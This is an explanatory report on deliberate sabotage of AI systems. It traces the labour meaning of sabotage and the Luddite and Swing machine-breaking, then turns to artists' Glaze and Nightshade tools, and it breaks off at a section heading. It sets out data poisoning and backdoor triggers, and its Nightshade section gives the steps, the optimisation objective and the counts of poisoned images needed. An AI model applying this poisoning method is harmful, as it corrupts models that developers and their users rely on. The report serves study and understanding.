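# Deliberate sabotage of AI systems by workers and communities who oppose them

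## What counts as sabotage of an AI system

Sabotage of an AI system means deliberately damaging it or making it work worse, out of opposition to the system or to how others use it. Some artists alter the pictures they post so that image generators will learn something false from them. Some website owners serve nonsense to the programs that collect text for chatbots. Some gig workers, such as couriers, mislead the software that assigns them jobs, and some people attack driverless taxis in the street.

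How common sabotage is depends heavily on what one counts. *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job* (Angelo, 2026) reports a survey in which 29% of employees admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. Writer, a company that sells AI agents to businesses, produced the survey with the research firm Workplace Intelligence. Its definition of sabotage included refusing to use AI tools, using tools the employer had not approved, and typing confidential information into public ones. ITPro's *How to prevent employees from sabotaging AI rollouts* adds opting out of AI training, which apparently means courses for staff. Pasting company secrets into an unapproved chatbot is a security risk, but it hardly shows opposition to AI. In an earlier edition of the survey, according to Workplace Insight's *A third of employees are quietly sabotaging workplace AI*, 31% of staff admitted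 to something that could pass for sabotage, but only about one in ten had deliberately lowered the quality of their work, tampered with performance metrics or refused to use AI altogether. Even this smaller group includes people who only refused to use AI.

### The labour movement's word

The word "sabotage" has had a broad meaning from the start. The French anarchist Émile Pouget, in *Sabotage*, traced it to slang for working clumsily, as if with blows of a *sabot*, a wooden shoe. The General Confederation of Labour, a French union federation, adopted it as a tactic at its Toulouse congress of 1897, where Pouget was a delegate. He credited the idea to Britain. Glasgow dockers lost a strike in 1889 after their employers replaced them with farm hands, and the employers then said they were satisfied with the farm hands' work. The dockers' secretary therefore told his members to go back and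 work as badly as the farm hands had. By Pouget's account, the employers offered the pay rise they had refused within days. The reasoning was that if labour is a commodity like hats, an employer who pays a low price should expect low quality.

The committee that proposed the tactic to the Toulouse congress recognized that workers on piece rates lose money when they slow down. It advised these workers to lower the quality of the goods instead, and added that they could also act on the machines if the employer owned them.

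In *Sabotage*, the American organiser Elizabeth Gurley Flynn (1917) defined the word as "the withdrawal of efficiency", meaning working slowly, botching the product or giving poor service, all inside the workplace and without physical violence. She applied it broadly, to railwaymen who follow every line of the rule book until the trains stop and to a waiter who tells a customer the truth about the lobster salad. Silk dyers of her day bulked out the thread with tin, zinc and lead, and she thought they would hurt their employers most by leaving the metal out and dyeing pure silk. All these acts reduce the employer's profit, though they may improve the product. Flynn wrote for the Industrial Workers of the World (IWW), a radical American union that later withdrew the pamphlet from its official literature.

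The economist Thorstein Veblen is usually credited with a fuller version of her phrase, "conscientious withdrawal of efficiency", which he attributed to the IWW in *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921). He thought the phrase too narrow. He considered strikes, lockouts and a manufacturer's decision to leave a plant idle to keep prices up all typical cases of sabotage. He blamed hostile newspapers for Americans' association of the word with high explosives.

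The advocates disagreed about damaging machinery. In his introduction to Pouget's pamphlet *Sabotage*, Arturo Giovannitti allowed workers to disable a machine for the length of a strike but not to destroy it. Pouget's own examples go further (The Anarchist Library, 2009). Tram workers in Lyon, for instance, poured cement into the track switches so that strikebreakers could not run the trams.

A meaning this wide would cover both an illustrator who takes her portfolio offline and someone who burns a robotaxi, a taxi with no human driver. The rest of this report therefore uses "sabotage" to mean deliberately damaging a system or making it work worse. Refusing to use a system or to work for it does not count. Flynn's test was the effect on the employer's profit, whereas this narrower definition depends on the effect on the system, so it includes botched work but not slow work, both of which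 Flynn counted. It also includes permanent destruction, which Giovannitti excluded. Machine-breaking is the destruction of machinery by workers or communities in a dispute over its use, and its best-known practitioners are the English Luddites of the 1810s.

### Intent, motive and means

An act counts as sabotage of an AI system if the person intended to make the system worse, was motivated by opposition to the system or its use, and made the system worse rather than only depriving it of something. In the table below, only the last row meets all three conditions.

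| Act | Degradation intended? | Opposition the motive? | Made worse, or deprived? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to use an AI tool at work | Usually not | Often | Deprived |
| Striking against a company that builds AI | Sometimes, as pressure | Yes | Deprived |
| Opting out: stating that a site's content may not go into training | No | Often | Deprived |
| Wearing a disguise to pass a face check and claim someone's benefits | No | No, money | Made worse, for one decision |
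| Smashing a delivery robot for fun | Yes | No | Made worse |
| Corrupting a rival's model, or a victim's for ransom | Yes | No, money | Made worse |
| Feeding false text to a crawler in protest at AI training | Yes | Yes | Made worse |

The last column needs some defence, because a model deprived of data may also perform worse. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes data strikes, in which people withhold or delete data, from data poisoning, in which they contribute data designed to thwart the technology. A large enough strike can greatly harm performance, but it leaves training data integrity intact, meaning that nobody has altered the data to mislead the model. Poisoning destroys that integrity by adding false data that may look true. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) applies the same distinction to writers of fan fiction, some of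 whom took their public stories down while others deliberately wrote sexually explicit ones.

Vincent and colleagues point out that data poisoning turns into a strike if the company detects the poisoned data and deletes it. Their example is AdNauseam, a browser tool that clicks every advertisement on a page and might make a user's click record so worthless that the operator has to discard it. It seems better to classify the act by what the person did than by how well the company cleaned up, so a failed poisoning would count as attempted sabotage.

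An act that belongs to a dispute over how a system treats people can be sabotage even if the saboteur hopes to gain from it. The Glasgow dockers wanted more money, and nobody in the labour tradition expected saboteurs to be disinterested. Vincent and colleagues list Uber and Lyft drivers who give false information about their availability among real-world data poisoners. Whether such a driver is also a saboteur depends on whether the driver is contesting how the app sets pay or just wants the next good fare, and an outsider often can't tell. Plain fraud is easier to classify. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes how the face-recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks or used deepfakes to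 claim unemployment benefits. This was not sabotage, because they had no quarrel with the service and needed it to keep working so that its approval would be worth something.

Intent matters because people often corrupt data without meaning to harm the system. Vincent and colleagues note that someone who lies on a dating site to protect their privacy makes the recommendations worse for everybody else, but that person is not a saboteur. Organised groups are harder to classify. In algorithmic collective action, many people coordinate changes to their own data or behaviour to steer an algorithm. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes one such strategy as technically closest to data poisoning, and in particular to "shilling", in which people feed a recommender system false preferences so that it favours a chosen product. A group can use the same technique to seek better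 treatment from an algorithm, and may have no wish to break it. If its members try to make the system fail until the operator gives in, they are committing sabotage.

### How a model learns, and where an opponent can reach it

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly runs examples through the function, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. A model that recognises road signs is trained on labelled photographs. The language model behind a chatbot is trained on passages of text, and the right answer is the next word or fragment of a word. Developers of large models gather much of their training material from public web pages using crawlers, which are programs that collect pages automatically. They train a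 general model on this material, then adjust it with smaller, more carefully prepared sets of examples, such as answers written by people and human comparisons of the model's replies.

The next stage is deployment, when a company puts the trained model into a product to process new inputs. Many products can share one underlying model, so a fault from training may appear in all of them.

An opponent can reach an AI system through its training data, the signals it receives in use, or its physical equipment. Almost anyone can reach the training data, because a person who publishes a page that a crawler collects can influence what a model learns without access to the developer's computers. Vassilev and colleagues warn that scraping many public sources makes large models more vulnerable for this reason.

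Signals in use are the inputs a deployed system uses to make decisions, such as camera images, locations, clicks, ratings, and jobs accepted or declined. Vassilev and colleagues cite altered stop signs that image-recognition models classified as speed-limit signs. Falsifying these signals doesn't change the model's parameters, and the errors stop when the false signals stop. The exception is a system whose operator retrains it on data collected in use, because the false signals can then become part of the training data.

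The physical equipment includes vehicles, cameras, cables and the data centres that house the computers on which models run. Attacking it requires no knowledge of machine learning. Such attacks also bear most directly on deployment safety, which is whether a system in use avoids harming its users and bystanders, including when someone interferes with it. A disabled sensor or a false signal can endanger a passenger within seconds, whereas poisoned data can hurt people only after a developer has collected it, trained a model on it and released the model.

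Data poisoning means placing altered or false examples where they will enter a model's training data, so that the model learns something wrong. Pouget's pamphlet, in a passage that The Anarchist Library reproduces, describes an earlier, similar tactic in which workers corrupted the patterns their replacements would copy. Before a strike at a fur factory in Philadelphia, the cutters reduced the coat patterns by about a third of an inch. The replacement workers followed the patterns, and none of the garments came out the right size.

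Some poisoning makes a model generally worse. Researchers showed this by training spam filters on spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail, which led the filters to block legitimate mail too. Targeted poisoning instead causes errors on a few chosen inputs. A backdoor is a behaviour, learned from poisoned data, that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, a small patch added to a picture can make a classifier give it whatever label the attacker picked.

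Degrading a model's general performance is a cruder form of sabotage than planting a specific behaviour. The damage usually shows up in the accuracy tests that developers run anyway, and the simplest methods may require poisoning a large percentage of the training data. A planted behaviour affects so few inputs that a model can have one and still score normally, and Vassilev and colleagues regard targeted poisoning as notoriously hard to defend against. Opponents who hope to make a large model useless to everyone have therefore chosen the harder task. A small group can do more with a specific target, whether its members are opponents of AI or criminals.

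### Three test cases

Suppose a courier declines every job that pays badly. The app may take longer to find a rider and the platform may have to offer more, but she has accurately told the software that she won't ride at that rate. Veblen might well have called this sabotage. Under the narrower definition it is refusal, even if a thousand couriers do it together. It would be sabotage if she accepted the jobs and abandoned them halfway to wreck the schedule.

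An artist who alters only her own pictures is harder to classify, but she is also committing sabotage. She adds a perturbation, a small change to the pixels that people barely notice but that changes how a model processes the image. This resembles opting out in that the pictures are hers and nobody has to collect them. However, an artist who opts out tells the developer something true, while the perturbation takes effect only if the developer treats the picture as an ordinary one and trains on it. The sabotage is mild if she only wants the model to fail at imitating her, and stronger if she wants it to fail for everybody. Her ownership of the pictures affects whether the act is lawful or justified, not whether it is sabotage.

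Whether image cloaking counts as sabotage makes a large difference to how common sabotage appears. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, searched 25 Reddit communities for actions against AI that people discussed or reported taking. In the communities devoted to fighting over AI, 55.8% of the actions targeted crawling or training data, mainly through cloaking, a method artists use. Only 4.6% involved data poisoning as the study classifies it. Sabotage therefore looks like a fringe activity even among committed opponents unless cloaking is counted, in which case it is one of the main things they talk about. Simply refusing access is also widespread. Zhang and colleagues note that by July 2025 more than a million customers of the internet company Cloudflare had chosen to block AI crawlers.

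The drunk who kicks a driverless car and breaks a sensor is the easiest of the three cases to classify. He may do as much damage as a protester and put the passenger in as much danger, but if he doesn't oppose the car or its use, this is ordinary vandalism. A crowd may include both drunks and opponents, so counting every damaged car could overstate the amount of sabotage.

The cases begin with the English machine-breakers. They then cover artists and website owners who interfere with training data, gig and office workers who distort what they supply to software at work, and finally people who attack robotaxis, data centres, AI laboratories and surveillance cameras.

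## The Luddites and machine-breaking in England

Between 1811 and 1816, textile workers in the English Midlands and North broke machines in the name of an invented leader, Ned Ludd. The first Luddites were Nottinghamshire framework knitters who had worked with machines all their lives, making stockings on a hand-worked knitting machine invented about two centuries earlier. "Luddite" later came to mean anyone who dislikes new technology. *Engines of Mischief* (Randall, 2006) describes separate disputes in three regions that shared the Luddite name and the same poor economic conditions. The war with Napoleon had damaged export markets, and poor harvests in 1810 and 1811 had raised food prices.

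### Three trades and their grievances

Most knitters worked in villages for merchants called hosiers, who paid them by the piece. Most rented their frames and owed the rent even in weeks when they produced nothing. By 1811 piece rates were falling, and some hosiers had begun to use wide frames for a cheaper kind of stocking. The worker knitted a flat sheet, and someone then cut stockings out of it and sewed them up. Women and apprentices could make the cloth for these "cut-ups" with little training. The knitters objected to the low wages and to the cut-ups, which they thought would ruin the trade's reputation, but they had never objected to wide frames that made pantaloons.

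In Yorkshire the machines themselves threatened the croppers, who finished woollen cloth by raising its surface and trimming it with heavy hand shears. The gig mill did the raising and the shearing frame did the trimming, so together they would abolish the trade. The cotton weavers of Lancashire and Cheshire faced the power loom, which by 1811 could weave coarse calico at a profit.

All three trades had looked to the law for protection. The knitters cited a charter from Charles II, which they believed allowed only stockings knitted in one piece and authorised the destruction of frames that made fraudulent goods. The croppers had relied on old statutes regulating their industry, until Parliament repealed them in 1809 after a campaign by the larger manufacturers. Griffin, in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, mentions a weavers' petition said to carry more than 130,000 signatures.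 The weavers got only an ineffective parliamentary committee in 1808. Soldiers shot two of them dead at mass meetings in Manchester. A strike won the weavers a 20% pay rise, but they lost it when trade slackened in late 1810.

### What they broke and what they spared

The first sabotage, early in 1811, was reversible. Knitters in the village of Arnold entered workshops and disabled frames making cut-ups by removing their jack-wires. According to Griffin, they left the wires in local churches and would return them if the hosiers met their terms on pay and working practices. The hosiers refused, and on 11 March, after a demonstration in Nottingham, a crowd smashed 50 or 60 frames at Arnold.

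Two weeks later a meeting of hosiers recommended a return to the old prices, and the agreement seems to have held for the summer. When it broke down in the autumn, the attacks resumed. At Bulwell in November, the defenders of a hosier's house shot one of the attackers dead, but the others forced their way in. They smashed the wide frames and the furniture but left the standard frames alone. Later the Luddites also broke frames whose operators, some of them women, worked at reduced rates, so the knitters were defending their position against lower-paid workers as well as against their employers.

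Luddites usually came at night in small disguised parties, with sentries and a watchword. In Yorkshire their discipline was almost military. In February 1812, about a hundred men with blackened faces surrounded a workshop at Marsh, near Huddersfield, and broke its shearing frames. They then answered a roll call by number instead of name, fired their pistols and marched off. Letters signed by Ludd often gave a machine's owner about a week to remove it, and raiders made similar threats in person. In a sworn statement in the National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?*, a witness from Linthwaite said the raiders' leader threatened to blow up the premises if they returned and found any machinery set up.

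The Yorkshire men could be just as selective. James Brook of Honley had recently bought a shearing frame and already dismantled it out of fear. The Luddites smashed it but left his hand shears undamaged. Other raids were less selective. At Horbury in April, some 300 men wrecked frames and cloth and set the bookkeeper's house on fire.

In Lancashire and Cheshire, large crowds attacked mills in daylight, amid food riots and radical politics. More than 3,000 people marched on one steam-weaving factory near Stockport and destroyed its looms. At Westhoughton, rioters burned down a mill with about 170 looms, a loss of over £6,000. Many of those involved had no job at stake. The men killed after an attack on Daniel Burton's mill at Middleton included two miners, a baker, a joiner and a glazier.

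In *Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution*, Horn (2005) puts the Midlands losses at about 1,000 frames out of 25,000, with the destroyed frames worth £6,000 to £10,000. He estimates the damage in all three regions at perhaps £100,000. Smaller waves followed until early 1817. Some of the harm fell on workers and small masters. Some hosiers carted their frames into town for safety, which left the knitters who had rented them without work. In Yorkshire the easiest targets were small masters who had reluctantly bought shearing frames to keep up with the big mills.

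### The state's reply

The big mills were much harder to attack. William Cartwright fortified his mill at Rawfolds with flagstones at the windows and had soldiers sleep inside. When a large party attacked it with sledgehammers and axes in April 1812, the defenders drove them off with heavy gunfire, and two wounded attackers died. Later that month gunmen killed another mill owner, William Horsfall, on his way home from market. After that the Yorkshire Luddites turned mainly to raiding houses for weapons.

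According to Horn, the government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, while Wellington first took fewer than 10,000 to fight the French in the Iberian Peninsula. Randall reports that in the spring of 1812 there were some 7,000 soldiers around Manchester, 4,000 in the Midlands and nearly 2,000 in Yorkshire. Local militia brought the total to perhaps 35,000. Magistrates also ran spies and probably tortured suspects.

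Until 1812, frame-breaking carried up to 14 years' transportation to a penal colony. On 20 March that year, Parliament passed the Frame Breaking Act, which made it a capital crime for two years. Anyone who had someone else's frame in the house when it was broken now had to tell the owner within 24 hours and go before a magistrate within 48, and failing to do so was a crime. Nottingham's town clerk had warned in February that a harsher law would backfire, because his informants would not give evidence that might hang a man. A second Act, in 1813, set the penalty at transportation for at least seven years.

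The 1812 Act covered the hosiery and lace trades but not the croppers' shearing frames, so the Yorkshire prisoners faced other charges. A special court sat at York from 2 to 12 January 1813, and the official *Report of proceedings under Commissions of Oyer & Terminer and Gaol Delivery* lists 64 accused. Three men were hanged on 8 January for Horsfall's murder (Luddite Bicentenary, *The execution of George Mellor, William Thorpe & Thomas Smith*, 2013). Fourteen more were hanged on 16 January, most of them for the attack on Rawfolds, according to Executed Today's *14 Luddites at York*.

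By then the main wave of machine-breaking had been over for eight months. Randall notes that it had largely stopped by the end of April 1812, when the remaining targets in the North were too well defended. In the Midlands the threat of hanging changed the mood, but extra troops arrived at the same time. The guards probably did more than the hangings to protect the machines.

### Bargaining by riot

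Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, argued that machine-breaking was often a sensible way to conduct a dispute, and called it "collective bargaining by riot". Historians had long described the Luddites as desperate people striking out at a change they could not stop. In many disputes the workers had no quarrel with the machines and broke them, as the employer's property, to press for better pay. Hobsbawm placed the Midlands Luddites in this group. He also cited earlier successes, such as the Northumberland miners who burned pit-head machinery in the 1740s and won a sizeable rise.

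His argument depended on how these trades worked. In 1814 Nottingham's town clerk described a strike against a firm whose knitters mostly owned their own frames, so they could hurt it just by stopping work. Most firms, however, rented frames out and controlled their workers through them, and the clerk thought breaking the frames was perhaps the most effective way to coerce those firms. Wrecking also stopped strikebreakers, since nobody could work on a broken machine. Poor workers scattered over dozens of villages, with no strike fund, could hardly have kept every neighbour from taking work otherwise.

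Hobsbawm accepted that some workers attacked machines because the machines saved labour, but argued that even these workers were defending their jobs and standing, and tolerated devices that threatened neither. Lancashire rioters in 1778–80 spared spinning jennies with up to 24 spindles and destroyed the larger ones, which suited only factories.

Randall's account suggests that the bargaining thesis fits Nottinghamshire much better than the North. The timing of the Midlands attacks supports this, because they eased when hosiers offered better prices, in March and again in December 1811, and increased when employers ignored the agreements. The croppers had nobody to bargain with, since the big mill owners intended to do without them. Randall saw the Lancashire crowds more as rebels against an occupying power than as negotiators.

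Historians disagree about how political the movement was. E. P. Thompson thought it came close to revolution. Malcolm Thomis saw little link to radical politics and thought machine-breaking reflected weak or absent trade unions. Randall rejects the claim about unions, because the croppers had one of the strongest unions in the provinces and the knitters collected over 10,000 signatures for a petition within days. Officials at the time disagreed too. In *Report of Luddite activity in Yorkshire, 1812*, Fitzwilliam, the Crown's representative in the county, told the government that July that he was "very confident" the situation there was less alarming than people supposed.

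Griffin objects to any single explanation of machine-breaking. Hobsbawm had linked wrecking to trades in which organised unions hardly existed, yet the Wiltshire shearmen who attacked mills in 1802 had a union of sorts. Griffin also accepts Matthew Roberts's finding that neither trade unionism nor appeals to the law were central in the knitting villages, though both were central in Nottingham itself. Machine-breaking could work as bargaining even if not everyone who took part had a plan.

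### Whether machine-breaking worked

The Luddites' gains were small and brief. Hosiers who raised the rates they paid knitters could not make their competitors do the same. The knitters then asked Parliament to regulate the trade, but the House of Lords rejected their bill in July 1812. In Yorkshire, most of the small workshops had lost or dismantled their shearing frames by early April of that year, but the large mills kept theirs and could still undercut everyone else. Burton gave up his power looms after rioters destroyed his house, but the weavers won no wider concession.

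Horn describes a consensus among historians that English machine-breakers had limited and temporary successes. He names David Landes and Joel Mokyr as influential sceptics who doubt that workers slowed mechanisation at all. The best textile evidence for their success comes from the West Country, where gig mills did not come into use until after 1815, but that region was already losing its trade to Yorkshire. Hobsbawm claimed only that wrecking could delay machines in particular places. He could not say how much of the delay was due to workers and how much to employers who had never much wanted the machines.

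Better evidence comes from the farms. Threshing, which separates grain from the husk, provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began to destroy these machines, and the unrest spread across southern and eastern England under the name of another invented leader, Captain Swing. The first offenders received only four days in gaol, and Griffin argues that workers elsewhere took this as vindication. Later courts sent 19 people to the gallows, 644 to prison and 505 to the penal colony in Van Diemen's Land.

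In *Rage against the Machines* (2020), Caprettini and Voth tested whether the machines caused the riots. They used farm surveys and advertisements in 60 regional newspapers to locate machines, then matched them to more than 3,000 incidents in 9,674 parishes. The incidents included arson and attacks on officials as well as machine-breaking. The chance of a riot was 13.6% in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1% in parishes with one or more.

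This comparison could mislead, for instance if farmers avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type, which affected the spread of machines but should not by itself have affected the mood of the labourers. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes entirely on clay had about half as many machines as parishes with no clay, and they also had fewer riots. Before 1830, soil type had no clear relation to unrest.

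By this method, each extra recorded machine led to 6.4 to 6.6 more riots. That is implausibly high, probably because most machines were never recorded. Of 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines, only 36 had advertisements mentioning one. If the records included about one machine in nine everywhere, the effect would be roughly 0.7 riots per actual machine, which is still large. The method also assumes that soil affected the riots only through the machines. Wheat districts may have differed in some other way that mattered only in 1830, and the absence of earlier unrest cannot rule that out.

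Machines were only part of the cause. The link between machines and riots was about three times as strong in parishes far from manufacturing towns, where displaced labourers had fewer other jobs nearby. It was also stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land on which labourers once kept animals. Both results are only suggestive. Voth told the American Economic Association that the riots resembled a wildfire, in which the dryness of the forest matters more than who throws the match.

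Hobsbawm thought the farm labourers were the most successful machine-breakers, because threshing machines did not return on anything like the old scale. Griffin finds that in many districts the machines were not in general use again until the start of the 1840s, while Horn puts the delay at a generation or more in most of the south. In the abstract of a working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the riot areas. They left this result out of the published article, so it deserves less weight.

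The riots perhaps succeeded because many farmers were half willing to lose their threshing machines, so it is hard to say how much credit the rioters deserve. Some farmers put their machines out in the open for the crowd to destroy. Lord Melbourne, the minister responsible for public order, had to rebuke magistrates who had recommended giving the machines up. Where labour was cheap and the parish had to support the unemployed, a threshing machine may have saved a farmer little.

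The political effects are also uncertain. Caprettini and Voth write that the riots ushered in a period of institutional reform, citing Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck's work on the Great Reform Act of 1832. But a reform crisis was already under way in 1830, and news of revolution in France had alarmed the government. The Act extended the vote to more men of property but not to farm labourers, so any political gain went mainly to people other than the labourers.

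### From looms to computers

Saboteurs attacked computers long before modern AI. In April 1980 an underground French group called CLODO, whose name stood for a committee to liquidate or subvert computers, raided the Toulouse offices of Philips and CII-Honeywell-Bull and destroyed computer records and programs. It attacked other targets in the area until 1983, including the American firm Sperry-Univac. The members said they were data-processing workers who objected to the use of computers to keep files on people and control them. They did not ask for higher pay or offer the companies terms. The police apparently never caught them, but French companies and government offices continued to computerise.

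The English record suggests that physical attacks work best against scattered, poorly guarded machines whose owners live nearby and are not sure they want them. A modern data centre is more like Rawfolds mill than a village workshop. The comparison is also weaker for software, because a company can run copies of a model in several places, whereas a smashed stocking frame was unusable until someone repaired it.

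Caprettini and Voth's study of the Swing riots is a weak basis for predicting unrest over AI. Threshing machines took away the main winter earnings of the largest group of workers in most English counties and created no new skilled jobs. Caprettini and Voth contrast this with more recent technologies, which displaced smaller groups of workers more gradually, but they add that the recent calm is not inevitable. Their main result is about what caused the riots, so it does not establish whether rioting benefited the workers.

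The history of the Luddites is least useful for understanding data poisoning. The Luddites hid their faces but sent owners signed letters stating which machine to remove and by when. Bargaining by riot depended on such demands, because an employer could give way only if he knew what the workers wanted. Someone who poisons training data usually needs the developer not to notice, and the developer then has no reason to negotiate.

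## Artists who alter their images: Glaze and Nightshade

Glaze and Nightshade are free programs that artists run on their pictures before posting them online. Each makes slight changes intended to make an image generator learn something false from the picture. Researchers at the University of Chicago released Glaze in March 2023 to stop people from copying an individual artist's style. In early 2024 they released Nightshade, which attacks the generator itself.

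This sabotage is more public than most data poisoning. Artists don't reveal which of their pictures they have poisoned, but the researchers published the method and told Google, Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI about Nightshade beforehand. The companies therefore know what the artists want, as the Nottingham hosiers knew what the Luddites wanted.

### Why artists turned to these tools

Text-to-image generators, which make a picture from a typed description, became popular in 2022. Their developers had trained them on hundreds of millions or billions of captioned images from the web, many of them copyrighted. Users soon found they could ask for a picture in the style of a living artist. The Polish fantasy painter Greg Rutkowski searched for his own name that year and found imitations, which he described to an online meeting of artists as "fake works, signed by my name."

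Typing an artist's name into an image generator imitates their style only if their pictures appear often in the training data. To imitate anyone else, a user fine-tunes the generator by training it a little further on perhaps 20 of the artist's works. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) call this style mimicry, and found in *Glaze* that the fine-tuning took an average of 18 minutes on a low-end graphics card. In an early case, a Reddit user fine-tuned a model on the work of the American illustrator Hollie Mengert and gave it away online.

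Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025) traces Glaze to the meeting where Rutkowski spoke. Kim Van Deun, a Belgian illustrator, had asked the Chicago researchers whether Fawkes, their program for hiding faces from recognition software, would also protect her art. It would not, but she told them about the meeting. Computer scientist Ben Zhao joined it and offered to help. The host, artist Karla Ortiz, said she would love a tool that produced bananas whenever someone used her name in a prompt.

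Shan and colleagues surveyed 1,207 people, nearly all of them professional or part-time artists. Almost all (97%) expected AI mimicry to reduce some artists' job security, and 77% rated the imitations they saw as successful or very successful. Artists' groups distributed the survey, so it probably over-represents people who were already worried. Many respondents objected mainly to scraping without permission or payment. One had "no problem" with a generator whose makers asked artists first and paid them.

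Artists had few other ways to respond. Ortiz and two other artists sued several AI companies in January 2023, but lawsuits take years. Artists can also stop posting their work, but they lose customers. More than 95% of the artists surveyed posted work online, and 53% of those had already cut back or expected to. Of the artists cutting back, 55% thought it would significantly hurt their careers. Opt-outs are free, but the Chicago researchers told MediaNama (2024) that developers had ignored them before and that nobody could reliably identify the violators.

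### How Glaze disguises a style

A typical image generator is a latent diffusion model, which works mostly on compressed descriptions of pictures. An encoder turns each picture into a list of numbers, called features, and similar pictures get similar numbers. During training, the model learns which features go with which captions. When a user types a prompt, the model produces matching features, and a decoder turns them into pixels. The encoder is sensitive to details that people overlook, so a carefully chosen change of a few shades per pixel can greatly alter the features.

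Glaze uses this gap between what people see and the features the encoder extracts. The program picks a target style that differs from the artist's own, but not so much that the changes would be visible. It makes a temporary copy of the picture in that style, keeping most of the colours and composition, and then searches for small pixel changes that bring the original's features close to the copy's. The Glaze Project, the team's website, gives the example of a realistic charcoal portrait that looks unchanged to people but that a model treats as an abstract in the style of Jackson Pollock. A generator fine-tuned on a set of such portraits should produce abstracts when prompted for the charcoal artist's style.

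In tests by Shan and colleagues, 93% of the artists judging the results said Glaze had protected the style. The figure was still 87% when only a quarter of an artist's online work had been altered with Glaze, which matters because most artists had posted unprotected work for years before the tool existed. Artists are good judges of style, but these artists also stood to benefit if the tool worked.

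The Glaze Project acknowledges that the tool's changes are easier to see on flat colours and smooth backgrounds. Glaze also does little for a style that the generator can already imitate, such as impressionism or a popular kind of anime, because the forger doesn't need to train it on the artist's pictures. The team says Glaze is "not a permanent solution", because a later technique may defeat it and expose pictures already posted.

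### How Nightshade corrupts a concept

Glaze works best when most of the pictures a forger uses have been altered with it. That is plausible for 20 works by one artist but not for a company's dataset of 600 million images. Earlier research had suggested that ruining a model's overall performance would require poisoning about 20% of its training data, or more than 100 million pictures in a dataset of that size.

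*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) avoids this obstacle by attacking one concept at a time, where a concept is a word that people use in prompts, such as "dog" or "anime". The researchers counted concepts in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a public dataset of 600 million images that many developers have used. More than 92% of the concepts each appeared with fewer than 0.04% of the images, a pattern the researchers call concept sparsity. To change what a model draws for "dog", an attacker therefore has to outweigh only the images of dogs and closely related things, and the size of the rest of the dataset hardly matters.

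The crude way to do this is to post pictures of cats with captions about dogs. In the researchers' tests, this worked more than 90% of the time with 1,000 pictures, but a program that compares captions with images caught 89% of the mislabeled ones. Nightshade gets a similar effect from pictures that do show dogs. It prepares them in three steps.

1. **Choosing captions.** From a collection of ordinary captioned pictures of dogs, the program finds the 5,000 captions closest in meaning to "dog" and picks some of them at random. The random choice makes it harder for a developer to repeat the procedure and identify the poisoned pictures.
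2. **Making anchor images.** The program asks an existing generator for "a photo of a cat", once for each poisoned picture it needs. These anchors are typical cats as the generator represents them. The artist never posts them.
3. **Altering the real pictures.** The program takes the dog picture that belongs to each chosen caption and changes it slightly until its features resemble those of a cat anchor.

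The last step is an optimisation problem:

min over δ of D(F(x + δ), F(xᵃ)), subject to ‖δ‖ < p

Here x is the original picture of a dog, δ is the perturbation, and x + δ is the picture the artist posts. The anchor image of a cat is xᵃ. F is the encoder, which turns a picture into features, and D is the distance between two sets of features. The program looks for the δ that brings the features of x + δ as close as possible to those of xᵃ. The condition on the right keeps the change hard to see by limiting its visible size, ‖δ‖, to at most p. Shan and colleagues measured visible size with LPIPS, a standard score for how different two pictures look to people, and set p at 0.07. In practice the program adds a penalty whenever the change exceeds p, then adjusts the pixels 500 times. Each picture took an average of 94 seconds on a powerful graphics card.

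A developer who collects the finished picture sees a dog with a caption about a dog, but the encoder produces features close to a cat's, so training links the word "dog" to cats. Poisoned pictures also influence the model more than ordinary ones because they all push it towards the same typical cat, while real photographs of dogs vary so much that their effects partly cancel out.

### What the tests found

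Shan and colleagues tested Nightshade on four models. They trained one from scratch on a million captioned images and updated three existing models, Stable Diffusion V2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd, with 100,000 new images each. Developers often update existing models because starting again is expensive. The researchers attacked 121 concepts (91 everyday objects and 30 art styles). They used an automatic classifier and 185 human raters to assess whether the generated pictures still matched the prompts.

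The attack succeeded 70–80% of the time with 50 poisoned pictures per concept, and more than 84% of the time with 200. When the model still generated the right thing, the result was often poor, such as a dog with six legs. The researchers prepared the poisoned pictures with the same encoder as the model under attack, which an artist usually couldn't do with a commercial generator. When they prepared them with one model and attacked another, 200 pictures still worked at least 72% of the time.

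The damage also spread to related concepts, so a user couldn't avoid it just by choosing a synonym. Poisoning "dog" spoiled "puppy" and "husky", and poisoning "fantasy art" spoiled pictures in the style of the fantasy painter Michael Whelan, whose name nobody had targeted. Even after the researchers trained one poisoned model on another 200,000 clean images, it still failed 84% of the time. That model had been poisoned with 500 pictures.

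Shan and colleagues poisoned 250 unrelated concepts in Stable Diffusion XL, using 100 pictures for each. The model then drew even untargeted things, such as seashells, noticeably worse, and it performed worse on standard measures than an image generator from 2017. When they poisoned 500 or more concepts, its output looked like random noise.

This collapse is less surprising than the attacks on single concepts. Poisoning 250 concepts with 100 pictures each takes 25,000 pictures. If the update again contained 100,000 clean images, a fifth of the new data was poison, the proportion earlier researchers had said an attacker would need. The model trained from scratch deteriorated as much once 500 concepts were poisoned, or about 5% of its data. In a dataset of 600 million images, 5% would be about 30 million pictures.

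### How many poisoned pictures a large model would take

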